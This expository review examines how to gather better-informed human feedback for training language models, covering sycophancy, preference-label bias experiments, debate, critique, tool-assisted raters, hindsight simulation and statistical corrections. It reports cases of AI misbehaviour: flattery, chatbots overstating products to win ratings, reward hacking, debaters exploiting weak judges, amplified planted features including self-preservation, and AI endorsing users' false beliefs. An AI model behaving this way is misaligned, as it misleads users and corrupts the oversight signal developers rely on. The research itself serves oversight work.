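Before release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by users' choices between answers, so it shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check. The expert testers came closer to an informed judgement, because they compared the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles and not only with what felt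 pleasant.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and give more weight to hands-on testing. It committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let some users try new versions early and comment on them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would bring the reward closer to an informed judgement if people come to regret advice they liked at first. But someone who has grown used to flattery may still be satisfied months later.

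### When a model's own answers shape the labels

In the cases so far, people or reward models approved the wrong answer, but training can also go wrong when raters choose correctly. The policy writes the answers that raters compare, and a preference label doesn't record why a rater preferred one. If the policy's best answers also tend to have an unwanted feature, correct labels will favour that feature.

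In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it gave either a good answer that kept mentioning "AI" or a bad answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a pair labelled "chosen" and "rejected". In 41.21% of pairs only the chosen answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did.

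To check that people would choose similarly, the researchers had 20 participants from the survey platform Prolific pick the best and worst of four answers for 50 prompts each. The answer picked as best was the only one to mention AI in 36.05% of cases, and the answer picked as worst was the only one in 1.31%. The participants had been told to judge qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and harmlessness, and their choices were consistent with those instructions.

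When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels preferred the one *with* "AI" 76.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. Best-of-16 sampling also amplified nine other planted features, including sexist claims, promotion of Coca-Cola and a drive for self-preservation.

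Better-informed raters would not have prevented this, since they would also have chosen the good answers. A developer could instead show raters pairs that differ only in the suspect feature, which would teach the reward model that the feature adds nothing. But even that may not stop the feature from becoming more common. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models that preferred answers without the word, and best-of-n sampling still made the word more common, because nearly all of this policy's good answers contained it. When they built a policy whose answers were about equally good with and without the word, the word did not become more common.

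Another remedy, repeatedly collecting new labels and refitting the reward model, suppressed the word by the fifth round, but the answers also improved more slowly. Two reward models designed to resist misleading features had the same drawback. A method for detecting the problem from clusters of similar answers had a false positive rate of 56%, too high to be practical.

Hahm and colleagues created the link between quality and the unwanted feature on purpose, and leave open whether such a link arises in ordinary training. They also made the bad answers very bad by having a model write instructions for doing harmful things, with no warnings included. With a weaker link, the effect was smaller, but sampling still raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33%. Pairs of this kind also amplified the feature when they made up only 5% of an otherwise ordinary dataset.

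The newer experiments therefore show that over-optimisation and unwanted side effects still occur in recent small models. Qwen3-4B, for example, used the word more often after training on the biased labels, even though the word had no special link to the model's own good answers. The experiments don't show how large these effects are in the biggest current chat models, which don't learn from human labels alone.

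## Helping raters judge with tools, critiques and debate

Most raters chose the broken Python function because it passed the test they tried. If an assistant had run both functions on [3, 1, 3, 2] and shown them the results, many would probably have chosen the working one. Liu and colleagues' raters had this kind of help, and their labels improved a reward model much more than ordinary labels did.

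Giving raters tools, critiques or debates is a direct way to get idealised feedback, because it changes what they know before they choose. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes the aim in Yudkowsky's terms, saying that ordinary feedback trains a model on a supervisor's immediate volition, when the developer would prefer her extrapolated volition. But the help usually comes from a language model too, and a rater who can't check an answer may be no better at checking the help.

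### Testing help against experts

Developers most need help with questions that nobody on hand can answer, but on those questions they can't tell whether the help worked. In 2021 Cotra proposed a way round this called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then use the model to do the task as well as they can, and experts are involved only at the end, to score the result. If the non-experts do nearly as well as the experts would have, the same method may also work on tasks that are too hard for the experts.

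Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with answer keys in place of the experts. Some participants answered specialised exam questions. Others answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words under a five-minute limit, too short to read the story. Participants could chat freely with an unreliable AI assistant. With its help, they beat the assistant's own score by about 10 percentage points and their unaided scores by up to 36 points.

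The final sample was only four people per task. Five people worked on each task, but the researchers excluded one from each group for doing too well alone (84% on the exam questions, compared with 57% for the others). This was reasonable, since sandwiching needs non-experts.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the assistant's. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and accepts an assistant that is right on 70% of the rest will score 82% without evaluating any arguments. This strategy stops helping once the assistant knows everything the person knows. The reanalysis isn't conclusive, because people may have chatted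 longer about harder questions.

### Search and code execution

Findeis and colleagues, whose planted errors human annotators often missed, also built an AI judge that uses tools. It compares two answers in three steps:

1. A language model decides which tools would help with each answer. If none would, an ordinary AI judge makes the choice.
2. The chosen tools run. The fact-checker splits an answer into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. The code tool runs programs and can write extra tests, and a third tool checks calculations by running code.
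3. A language model reads the results alongside the question and both answers, and picks one.

On the pairs with planted errors, the tools raised GPT-4o's agreement with the gold label from 63% to 81% when it was given a simple prompt. With a longer prompt, which among other things told GPT-4o to write its own answer before judging, agreement was already 78% without the tools, and they raised it only to 80%. A developer who used only the simple prompt as a baseline would greatly overestimate what web search had added.

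Tools helped most with difficult programs. Each pair the judges compared had a correct solution from an existing dataset and a wrong one written by GPT-4. Without tools, the AI judges picked the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, perhaps because they favour text that resembles their own. Running the code raised the accuracy of the judge with the longer prompt from 38% to 72%, since a failed test is good evidence whatever style the judge prefers.

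Judges did better with tools on one set of mathematics problems but not on another, made up of 116 problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. On those, judges with tools reached only about 56%, and the longer prompt without tools did better. On easy programs, where strong judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered agreement by up to 9%. Some errors came from choosing the wrong tool, such as checking facts when the better answer was the one that refused to do something unsafe.

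These experiments replaced the rater, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested whether similar tools help people. Crowd workers judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the gold labels came from more careful raters. An AI fact-checker with web search was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of workers. Using the workers' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

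The researchers then tried nine forms of help on the difficult sentences. Only one clearly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed workers the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. Because nine forms were tested, this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.023). In a follow-up with more ratings per sentence, combining the AI with workers who had this evidence reached 91.3%. However, the comparison figure of 89.3% came from an earlier round, and workers improved with practice, so the evidence may not explain the whole increase.

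### Critiques

A critique model reads an answer and points out possible faults for the rater to check. Bowman and colleagues cite 2022 work by Saunders and colleagues as early evidence that language models can help people with difficult tasks in this way. In the larger scheme behind that work, people also train the critic with feedback, so each generation of critics helps them supervise the next.

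In 2024 McAleese and colleagues tested a critic called CriticGPT. According to Jain and colleagues, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. There was also a trade-off, because a critic that reported more faults also reported more that didn't exist.

Suppose 50 of 100 programs are faulty. A cautious critic finds 30 of the faulty programs and wrongly reports faults in 5 of the sound ones, while a thorough critic finds 45 and wrongly reports faults in 25. A rater who believes every report will make 25 mistakes with the cautious critic (20 missed faults and 5 false alarms) and 30 with the thorough one. A rater who can run the programs will dismiss the false alarms, and so make 20 mistakes with the cautious critic and 5 with the thorough one. The best critic therefore depends on how well the rater can check its claims, and the raters who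 most need help are the least able to use a thorough one.

An assistant can avoid inventing faults by suggesting what to check instead of claiming to have found a fault. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually right, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also received a list of points to investigate, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Experts had confirmed that whenever GPT-4 was wrong, at least one point on the list was likely to lead towards the right answer.

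The lists didn't make participants more accurate. Those who had them were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

This is a discouraging result for idealised feedback generally, because these people had far more time than most raters, access to the web and $17.50 per question. The answers were unusually hard to look up, because the researchers had written or reworded the questions to prevent it. But a developer can't assume that a rater with time and a search engine will catch a model's mistakes, especially if the rater has already read the model's answer.

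### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. If one debater says that the broken Python function works because it handles 1, 2, 2, 3 correctly, the other can reply that it fails on 3, 1, 3, 2. The judge can then see that the function is broken without having to think of the counterexample.

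Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an early study with people as judges, many errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent would have a reason to point out that evidence.

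Early results depended on whether the debaters had information the judge lacked. In 2024, Khan and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Under consultancy, however, more capable advisers made judges less accurate. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks and found that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

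Later studies recruited people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. Each person gave a first verdict, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, and then gave a final verdict.

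| Judges | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 71.1% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 69.0% | 64.3% |

Judges' accuracy was 63.2% before debate and 61.4% before consultancy. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant for sceptical judges (p = 0.2), so the evidence for debate comes mostly from judges with mainstream views. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer often talked these judges out of correct verdicts.

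Much of debate's advantage comes from making the single adviser wrong half the time. The published counts imply that judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who was right, and 37% of the time after hearing one who was wrong. If they had responded the same way to an adviser who was right 75% of the time, they would have scored 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37%, or about 72%, slightly better than with debate. Debate therefore looks best when a developer has reason to think the adviser is often wrong or has learned to mislead people. If the adviser is usually right, debate would mainly be useful for catching the remaining errors.

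In another experiment consistent with this, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people four difficult questions each and let them question a model that had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. When the model was wrong, people who had read both sides were more accurate, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

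The newest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

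Guessing could explain about half of the improvement, because the debate group started below chance and would have reached 50% by ignoring their beliefs and answering at random. Participants who read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance.

Combining several people's verdicts gave better results. The accuracy of a vote weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. Having people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements, but keeping only these would discard nearly three quarters of the labels.

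Among AI judges without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may have been due to chance. A developer who uses AI labels can't assume that a method that helps people will also help the AI judge.

These experiments measure whether judges reach the right answer, not whether their labels would train a better model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) addresses the second question by using debate to label rewards. The judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's argument. Carro and colleagues also describe two other 2026 training studies. In one, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary AI feedback did. Reward hacking is when a model earns reward without doing what the developer wanted. In the other, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy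 in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### When the assistant steers the rater

The main objection to giving raters this help is that they may adopt the assistant's opinion. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which could remove the benefit of involving people. The labels would then reflect the AI's judgement, like those from the contractors who secretly let a chatbot do their ratings.

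Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the influence of AI suggestions in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. The workers read excerpts from community conversations, many of them about vaccination, and marked the themes in each one. Some saw themes suggested by an AI and others worked alone.

Without suggestions, workers chose by majority about 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the interface presented them. The suggestions influenced workers even when they were told that an AI had made them. Workers spent longer on each excerpt with suggestions (66 to 79 seconds) than without them (54 seconds), although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also felt more confident in their answers when they had suggestions.

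Choosing themes is partly a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't show that workers became less accurate, but it does show how suggestions can make gold labels unreliable. GPT-4's score for matching the workers' majority verdicts rose from 0.47 to 0.79 (out of 1) once those workers had seen its suggestions, though its labels hadn't changed. The suggestions also changed the findings. The number of excerpts in which people seemed to base vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19.

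Preference labels may also be subject to *anchoring*, in which a person's judgement stays close to the first answer they see. Good suggestions can still help. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), annotators with suggestions were more accurate and agreed more often. They accepted about 70% of the suggestions in both rounds, which the paper presents as evidence that they remained critical. This evidence is weak, since people could accept the same share each time without accepting the right ones.

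Jain and colleagues found that workers who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, up from 71% without help. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than workers without help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Workers who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79% of the time when the AI was right, and did no worse than workers without help when it was wrong.

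### Limiting the assistant's influence

The simplest precaution is to show raters the evidence without a verdict. For the two Python functions, a rater could see the output of each test without being told which function to prefer. The assistant can still influence the rater by choosing which tests to run and which passages to quote, but the rater can check a quotation more easily than a model's overall opinion.

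A second precaution is to show raters the case for each side. Jain and colleagues tried a short debate, showing workers one AI explanation of why a sentence was accurate and another of why it was not. This removed both the harm when the AI was wrong and the benefit when it was right, possibly because workers ignored both explanations. Rahman's judges, who could question the debaters over three rounds, did benefit, but their sessions took about 11 minutes each.

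A rater could also choose before seeing any advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance on AI. It's a partial remedy at best, since Rahman's judges all gave a first verdict and about half of those who were right still changed their minds when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. About three quarters of those who were wrong changed their minds when the adviser was right.

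Recording a rater's verdict both before and after advice is useful even if giving the first verdict doesn't prevent persuasion. On questions with known answers, a developer can compare how often the advice corrects raters with how often it misleads them. If the two happen equally often, the assistant is persuading raters without making them more accurate overall. Rahman's advisers corrected people more often than they misled them, but they still misled many.

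Developers would need to repeat such checks, because raters' performance changes over time. Between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of workers without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. In the last round, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate. Help that suits new raters may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

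*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead has the person carry out checks on a model's claim. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly. If these rates are at most 20% and 10%, a false claim will survive one check at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks less than 3% of the time. But the checks have to be independent. A rater who tried the broken Python function on three lists of small numbers, all in ascending order, would see it pass every time.

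## Asking for feedback after the outcome is known

A rater with good tools can check a fact or run a program, but the results of advice often appear only later. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three models has it. The chatbot wrongly says the cheapest one does. She buys it, gives the chatbot five stars, and then finds out at home that the television is only 4K.

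Her rating was partly a forecast of how the purchase would turn out, based on the chatbot's own claim. Training on such ratings rewards answers that raise expectations, whether or not the product meets them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose instead collecting *hindsight feedback*, which raters give after seeing the outcome. They simulate the outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

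### Foresight and hindsight value

The user's utility U measures how well things go after the conversation. It is a sum of rewards over time, in which a discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *foresight value* of an answer is the utility the user expects after reading it. Its *hindsight value* is the utility expected under a *world model*, which predicts what will follow from the user's actions.

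In this example, a suitable television has a utility of 1, an unsuitable one −1, and leaving the shop 0. After the conversation, the shopper thinks the cheapest television has 8K with probability q, so she expects a utility of 2q − 1 from buying it and buys it if q is above one half. Under the world model, the probability is 0.3, so the expected utility of the purchase is 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4.

| What the chatbot does | q | Shopper's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
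|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints that it has 8K | 0.6 | Buys | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Insists that it has 8K | 0.9 | Buys | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Admits that it probably doesn't | 0.3 | Leaves | 0 | 0 |

Training on foresight value favours the boldest claim. Under hindsight value, that claim scores no higher than the hint, and the honest answer scores highest.

This works only if the chatbot's claims are kept out of the world model's prompt. A language model prompted with the claim that the television has 8K may well generate an outcome in which that claim is true. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the prompt, so that the chatbot can affect the outcome only by changing what the shopper does. The conversation may still affect the label directly, because the rater sees it along with the outcome and may reward a pleasant manner.

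This method replaces the rater's guess with a simulated outcome, so the developer doesn't need to know what the rater believed, as they would for a correction based on a belief model.

### Training on simulated outcomes

In the main experiment, the procedure has five steps:

1. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbots of two shops. Each shop offers three products, and only its chatbot can see their full list of features.
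2. At each shop, the shopper buys one of the products or leaves.
3. The world model generates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the shopper's requirement.
4. A rater compares the two visits with their outcomes in view and picks the better one.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these preference labels, either through a reward model or with direct preference optimisation.

Llama 3.1 70B simulated the shopper, the world model and the rater, so none of the training labels came from people. The comparison chatbot learned from labels that the same simulated rater gave without seeing outcomes. Each task had 10,000 training labels, and the chatbots were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

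Liang and colleagues measured true utility much as in the table above, except that the score for a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. When they trained Llama 2 7B using a reward model based on immediate labels, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight labels, true utility was 0.18. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

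The researchers also checked the simulated rater against people. For each of ten scenarios, 30 people dealt with two shops' chatbots and chose the one they preferred. The majority agreed with the simulated rater in all ten. Ten scenarios is a small sample, since a rater that matches the majority 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time. The description of this check doesn't mention outcomes, so the check seems to support the simulated rater's immediate choices more than its hindsight ones.

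### How people rated the chatbots

The main human study had 200 participants and ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate labels and ten used one trained on hindsight labels. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Next, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

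| | Immediate labels | Hindsight labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, so a developer relying on them alone would have had no reason to prefer either. But users of the chatbot trained on immediate labels did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. Their first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility (p = 0.47), whereas first ratings of the other chatbot did (p = 0.0005). Immediate ratings may therefore be more informative when a model is already fairly honest.

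Among these participants, the differences after the outcome are large and very unlikely to be due to chance. They are weaker evidence about advice in general, because the chatbots' replies were written in advance for only ten scenarios. Nobody paid for a television or lived with it, and the typical participant finished in about five minutes. Participants learned the outcome from a message saying whether the product met a fixed requirement, which is much easier to judge than whether someone chose the right career.

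### Better help that felt worse

Immediate ratings can also be too low. In a Microsoft Research experiment, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues had 297 American adults each write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3 (*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, 2026). One brief was on whether a city should adopt a four-day work week, and the other on how to launch a hybrid-work model for a client.

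For the first brief, about half the participants had an assistant that made them plan before it wrote anything. It asked what they wanted to say, to whom and why, then offered choices about structure and analysis. The others had the same model in an ordinary chat window.

GPT-5.4 scored the briefs on seven criteria, each from 1 to 4. Its first scores were sensitive to layout, so the researchers removed the formatting and repeated the scoring. The planning group's briefs then scored 0.089 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.155), a small effect. Human raters found a larger difference of 0.44 points on a subset of 107 briefs, but they saw the original formatting, which may have favoured the planning group.

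Yet the planning group rated the AI's helpfulness at 4.40 out of 5, while the others rated it at 4.77. The planning group also felt less in control and found the work more demanding.

These lower ratings may have been justified. The planning group spent 27.8 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16.4 for the others, and someone could reasonably think that a slightly better brief wasn't worth another 11 minutes. But participants gave their ratings without seeing any scores and had used only one version of the assistant, so they had little basis for judging how much the planning had helped.

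They also gave the ratings before they could take a later benefit into account. Nobody had the planning tool for the second brief, but those who had used it earlier wrote slightly better briefs (by 0.070 points) in about the same time as the others. Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study, and the evidence for this benefit is weaker (p = 0.037). If the benefit is real, a developer training on the first ratings would remove a feature that makes people better at using AI.

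Asking later helps only if the outcome depends on the quality that the first rating missed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions that made it more objective or more sycophantic. When simulated users repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But when participants used the assistants for feedback on their emails, the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. Showing those participants how good their emails were would probably not have raised the objective version's ratings much, because its greater accuracy hadn't led to noticeably better emails.

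### Errors and gaps in the simulation

Hiding the conversation from the world model removes an incentive to mislead, but it doesn't make the world model correct. If it wrongly predicts that a knee brace will prevent stress fractures, the policy will learn to recommend knee braces, and raters who see the simulated recoveries will approve.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker world model by replacing Llama 3.1 70B with the small assistant's own model. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because whether a product meets a requirement depends on a short list of features. Predicting what a person will do with advice is harder. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) notes that a description of a user can look reasonable yet omit information needed to reproduce that user's behaviour, and that the omission becomes apparent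 only when someone runs the simulation.

Even a correct simulation can leave out information the rater needs. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight labels mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable option, so the shopper bought it. It had adjustable racks, and nothing in the outcome revealed the cheaper model. The researchers call this *partial hindsight*. Under *oracle hindsight*, the rater sees the full information, including what the other products would have offered. Real customers seldom get that, so follow-up ratings of real purchases would have the same problem.

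Developers don't need a simulator when the real outcome is known immediately. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method for training agents in which a model scores a recorded action twice, first without seeing its result and then with it. If an agent in a simulated house tries to take an apple from a cabinet and succeeds, the second score takes that success into account. Medical or career advice rarely produces such a quick and clear result.

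### Slow outcomes

Any follow-up has to end at some point. Liang and colleagues prove that if the rater sees N steps of the outcome, the measured difference in utility between two policies is off by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. As a share of the largest possible difference, the error is at most γ^(N+1). With 20 steps, this limit is 11% if γ = 0.9 and 81% if γ = 0.99, which gives the distant future much more weight. The guarantee is therefore weakest for decisions with long-lasting effects. For example, a rater asked after the marathon would know whether the runner finished, but not whether he had permanently damaged his knee.

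The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a delayed follow-up with real users is feasible. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a personal matter, such as health, a career or a relationship. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later. Three quarters of participants reported following the advice, but their well-being did not improve.

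That is useful evidence about the advice as a whole, but it would make a poor preference label for a single answer. Someone's well-being after two weeks also depends on work, family and sleep, and good career advice may make the first two weeks harder.

Many users will never report an outcome. Kewenig and colleagues invited their participants to a short survey three days later, with a chance of winning over £30, and only about half took part. If people with bad outcomes reply at a different rate from people with good ones, the ratings will be biased. For example, if advice works for 80 users in 100, and a tenth of the satisfied users reply but half of the disappointed ones do, the developer will receive 8 good ratings and 10 bad ones.

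### Luck and hindsight bias

An outcome also reflects luck. Suppose one treatment works 70% of the time and another 50%, and a rater compares one patient's result from each. The better treatment will look better in 35% of comparisons and worse in 15%, and the rest will be ties. If raters split the ties evenly, they will prefer the better treatment in 60% of comparisons. This error is random, so a developer can make up for it with more labels.

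More labels won't help when bad outcomes are rare but severe. Suppose that travelling without insurance saves £50 on 99 trips in 100 but costs £20,000 on the other. Skipping insurance therefore costs about £150 per trip on average. But raters who each see how only one trip turned out will prefer the advice to skip it 99% of the time, however large the rare loss is. Ratings given before the trip might be better here, because a sensible rater would consider the risk. A simulator could also help by running the same trip hundreds of times and showing the rater the full range of results, which no real traveller can see.

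People who know an outcome also tend to overestimate how predictable it was (*hindsight bias*). A patient whose treatment failed may decide that the chatbot should have predicted the failure, even if it correctly gave a 70% chance of success. Training on ratings affected by this bias could make a model less likely to recommend reasonable risks. Asking raters to judge the outcome and the quality of the advice separately might reduce the problem, but they would still have to set aside what they know about the outcome when judging the advice.

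### When advice changes the person who judges it

The definition of utility treats the user's preferences as fixed, but advice can change them. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about a quarrel with his brother, and it tells him he was entirely right. A month later the brothers aren't speaking, and he is pleased that he stood his ground. His later rating would be as high as his first, even though he had wanted to make peace before the conversation.

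*Tailored to you* (2026) cites experiments in which sycophantic advice affected how people felt about their relationships. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used language models to look for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately, so a later rating would have caught those mistakes. In another group of about 50, people had adopted false beliefs that the AI had endorsed, such as conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of them still held the beliefs, so they might have rated the AI highly even if asked later.

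Hindsight simulation prevents a policy from gaining by distorting the predicted outcome, but the policy can still gain by changing what the evaluator wants. One precaution is to ask users before the conversation what they want, and judge the outcome by that. The shopping experiments in effect did this, because each shopper's requirement was fixed from the start. With this precaution, the man's original wish to make peace would count against the advice. But some changes of mind are improvements. If he had learned during the conversation that his brother had been stealing from him, it would be a mistake to hold him to that wish.

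## Predicting informed judgements from cheap labels

Informed judgements are expensive, whether they come from experts, debates or follow-ups after the outcome. A developer who can't afford one for every pair of answers may still afford a few hundred, and can combine them with thousands of cheap labels from crowd workers or an AI judge. This can be done either by calculating how the two kinds of label differ or by training a model to predict the informed judgements.

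### Correcting an average

Suppose crowd workers compare two chat models on 10,000 prompts and prefer model A on 62% of them. The developer wants to know how often experts with plenty of time would prefer it. On another 300 prompts, drawn at random from the same source, both the crowd and the experts choose. Here the crowd prefers A 61% of the time and the experts 52%, so the crowd overrates A by 9 points. Subtracting this from the large sample gives:

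estimate = 62% − (61% − 52%) = 53%

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for cheap labels from a machine-learning model, but the arithmetic is the same for labels from a crowd. For averages, it is a version of the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used. The correction doesn't require a theory of why the cheap labels are wrong.

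The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of (cheap − expert) / 300 + variance of cheap / 10,000)

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the first term. If the crowd and the experts chose differently on 75 of the 300 prompts, the margin is 5.6 points. Experts might prefer A from 47% to 59% of the time, so the developer still can't tell which model they think is better. Collecting a million crowd labels would hardly reduce the margin. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,150 prompts judged by experts. The uncorrected 62% has a margin of only 1 point, but it estimates the crowd's preference rather than the experts'. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many gold labels a study needs.

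The experts' 300 labels alone would have given 52%, with a margin of 5.7 points. In this example, then, the 10,000 crowd labels added almost nothing. *PPI++* (2023) improves the method by giving the cheap labels a weight λ that depends on how well they predict the expensive ones:

estimate = 52% + λ × (62% − 61%)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the crowd's labels. The best value here is about 0.5, which gives 52.5%. The table shows how the margin, in percentage points, depends on how often the crowd and the experts disagree.

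| Disagreement on the 300 prompts | Experts only | Original correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5.7 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 35% | 5.7 | 6.7 | 5.4 |

At 25% disagreement, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 400 expert labels, so the 10,000 crowd labels add about as much precision as 100 more expert labels would. Agreement rates for preference labels are mostly between 60% and 80%, so many real datasets would gain this much or less. The same problem arises with AI judges. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to judge comparisons involving GPT-4-1106-Preview, an older model that had won about 76% of them. GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences 68.34% of the time. At that rate, the original correction would give a wider margin of error than the human labels alone.

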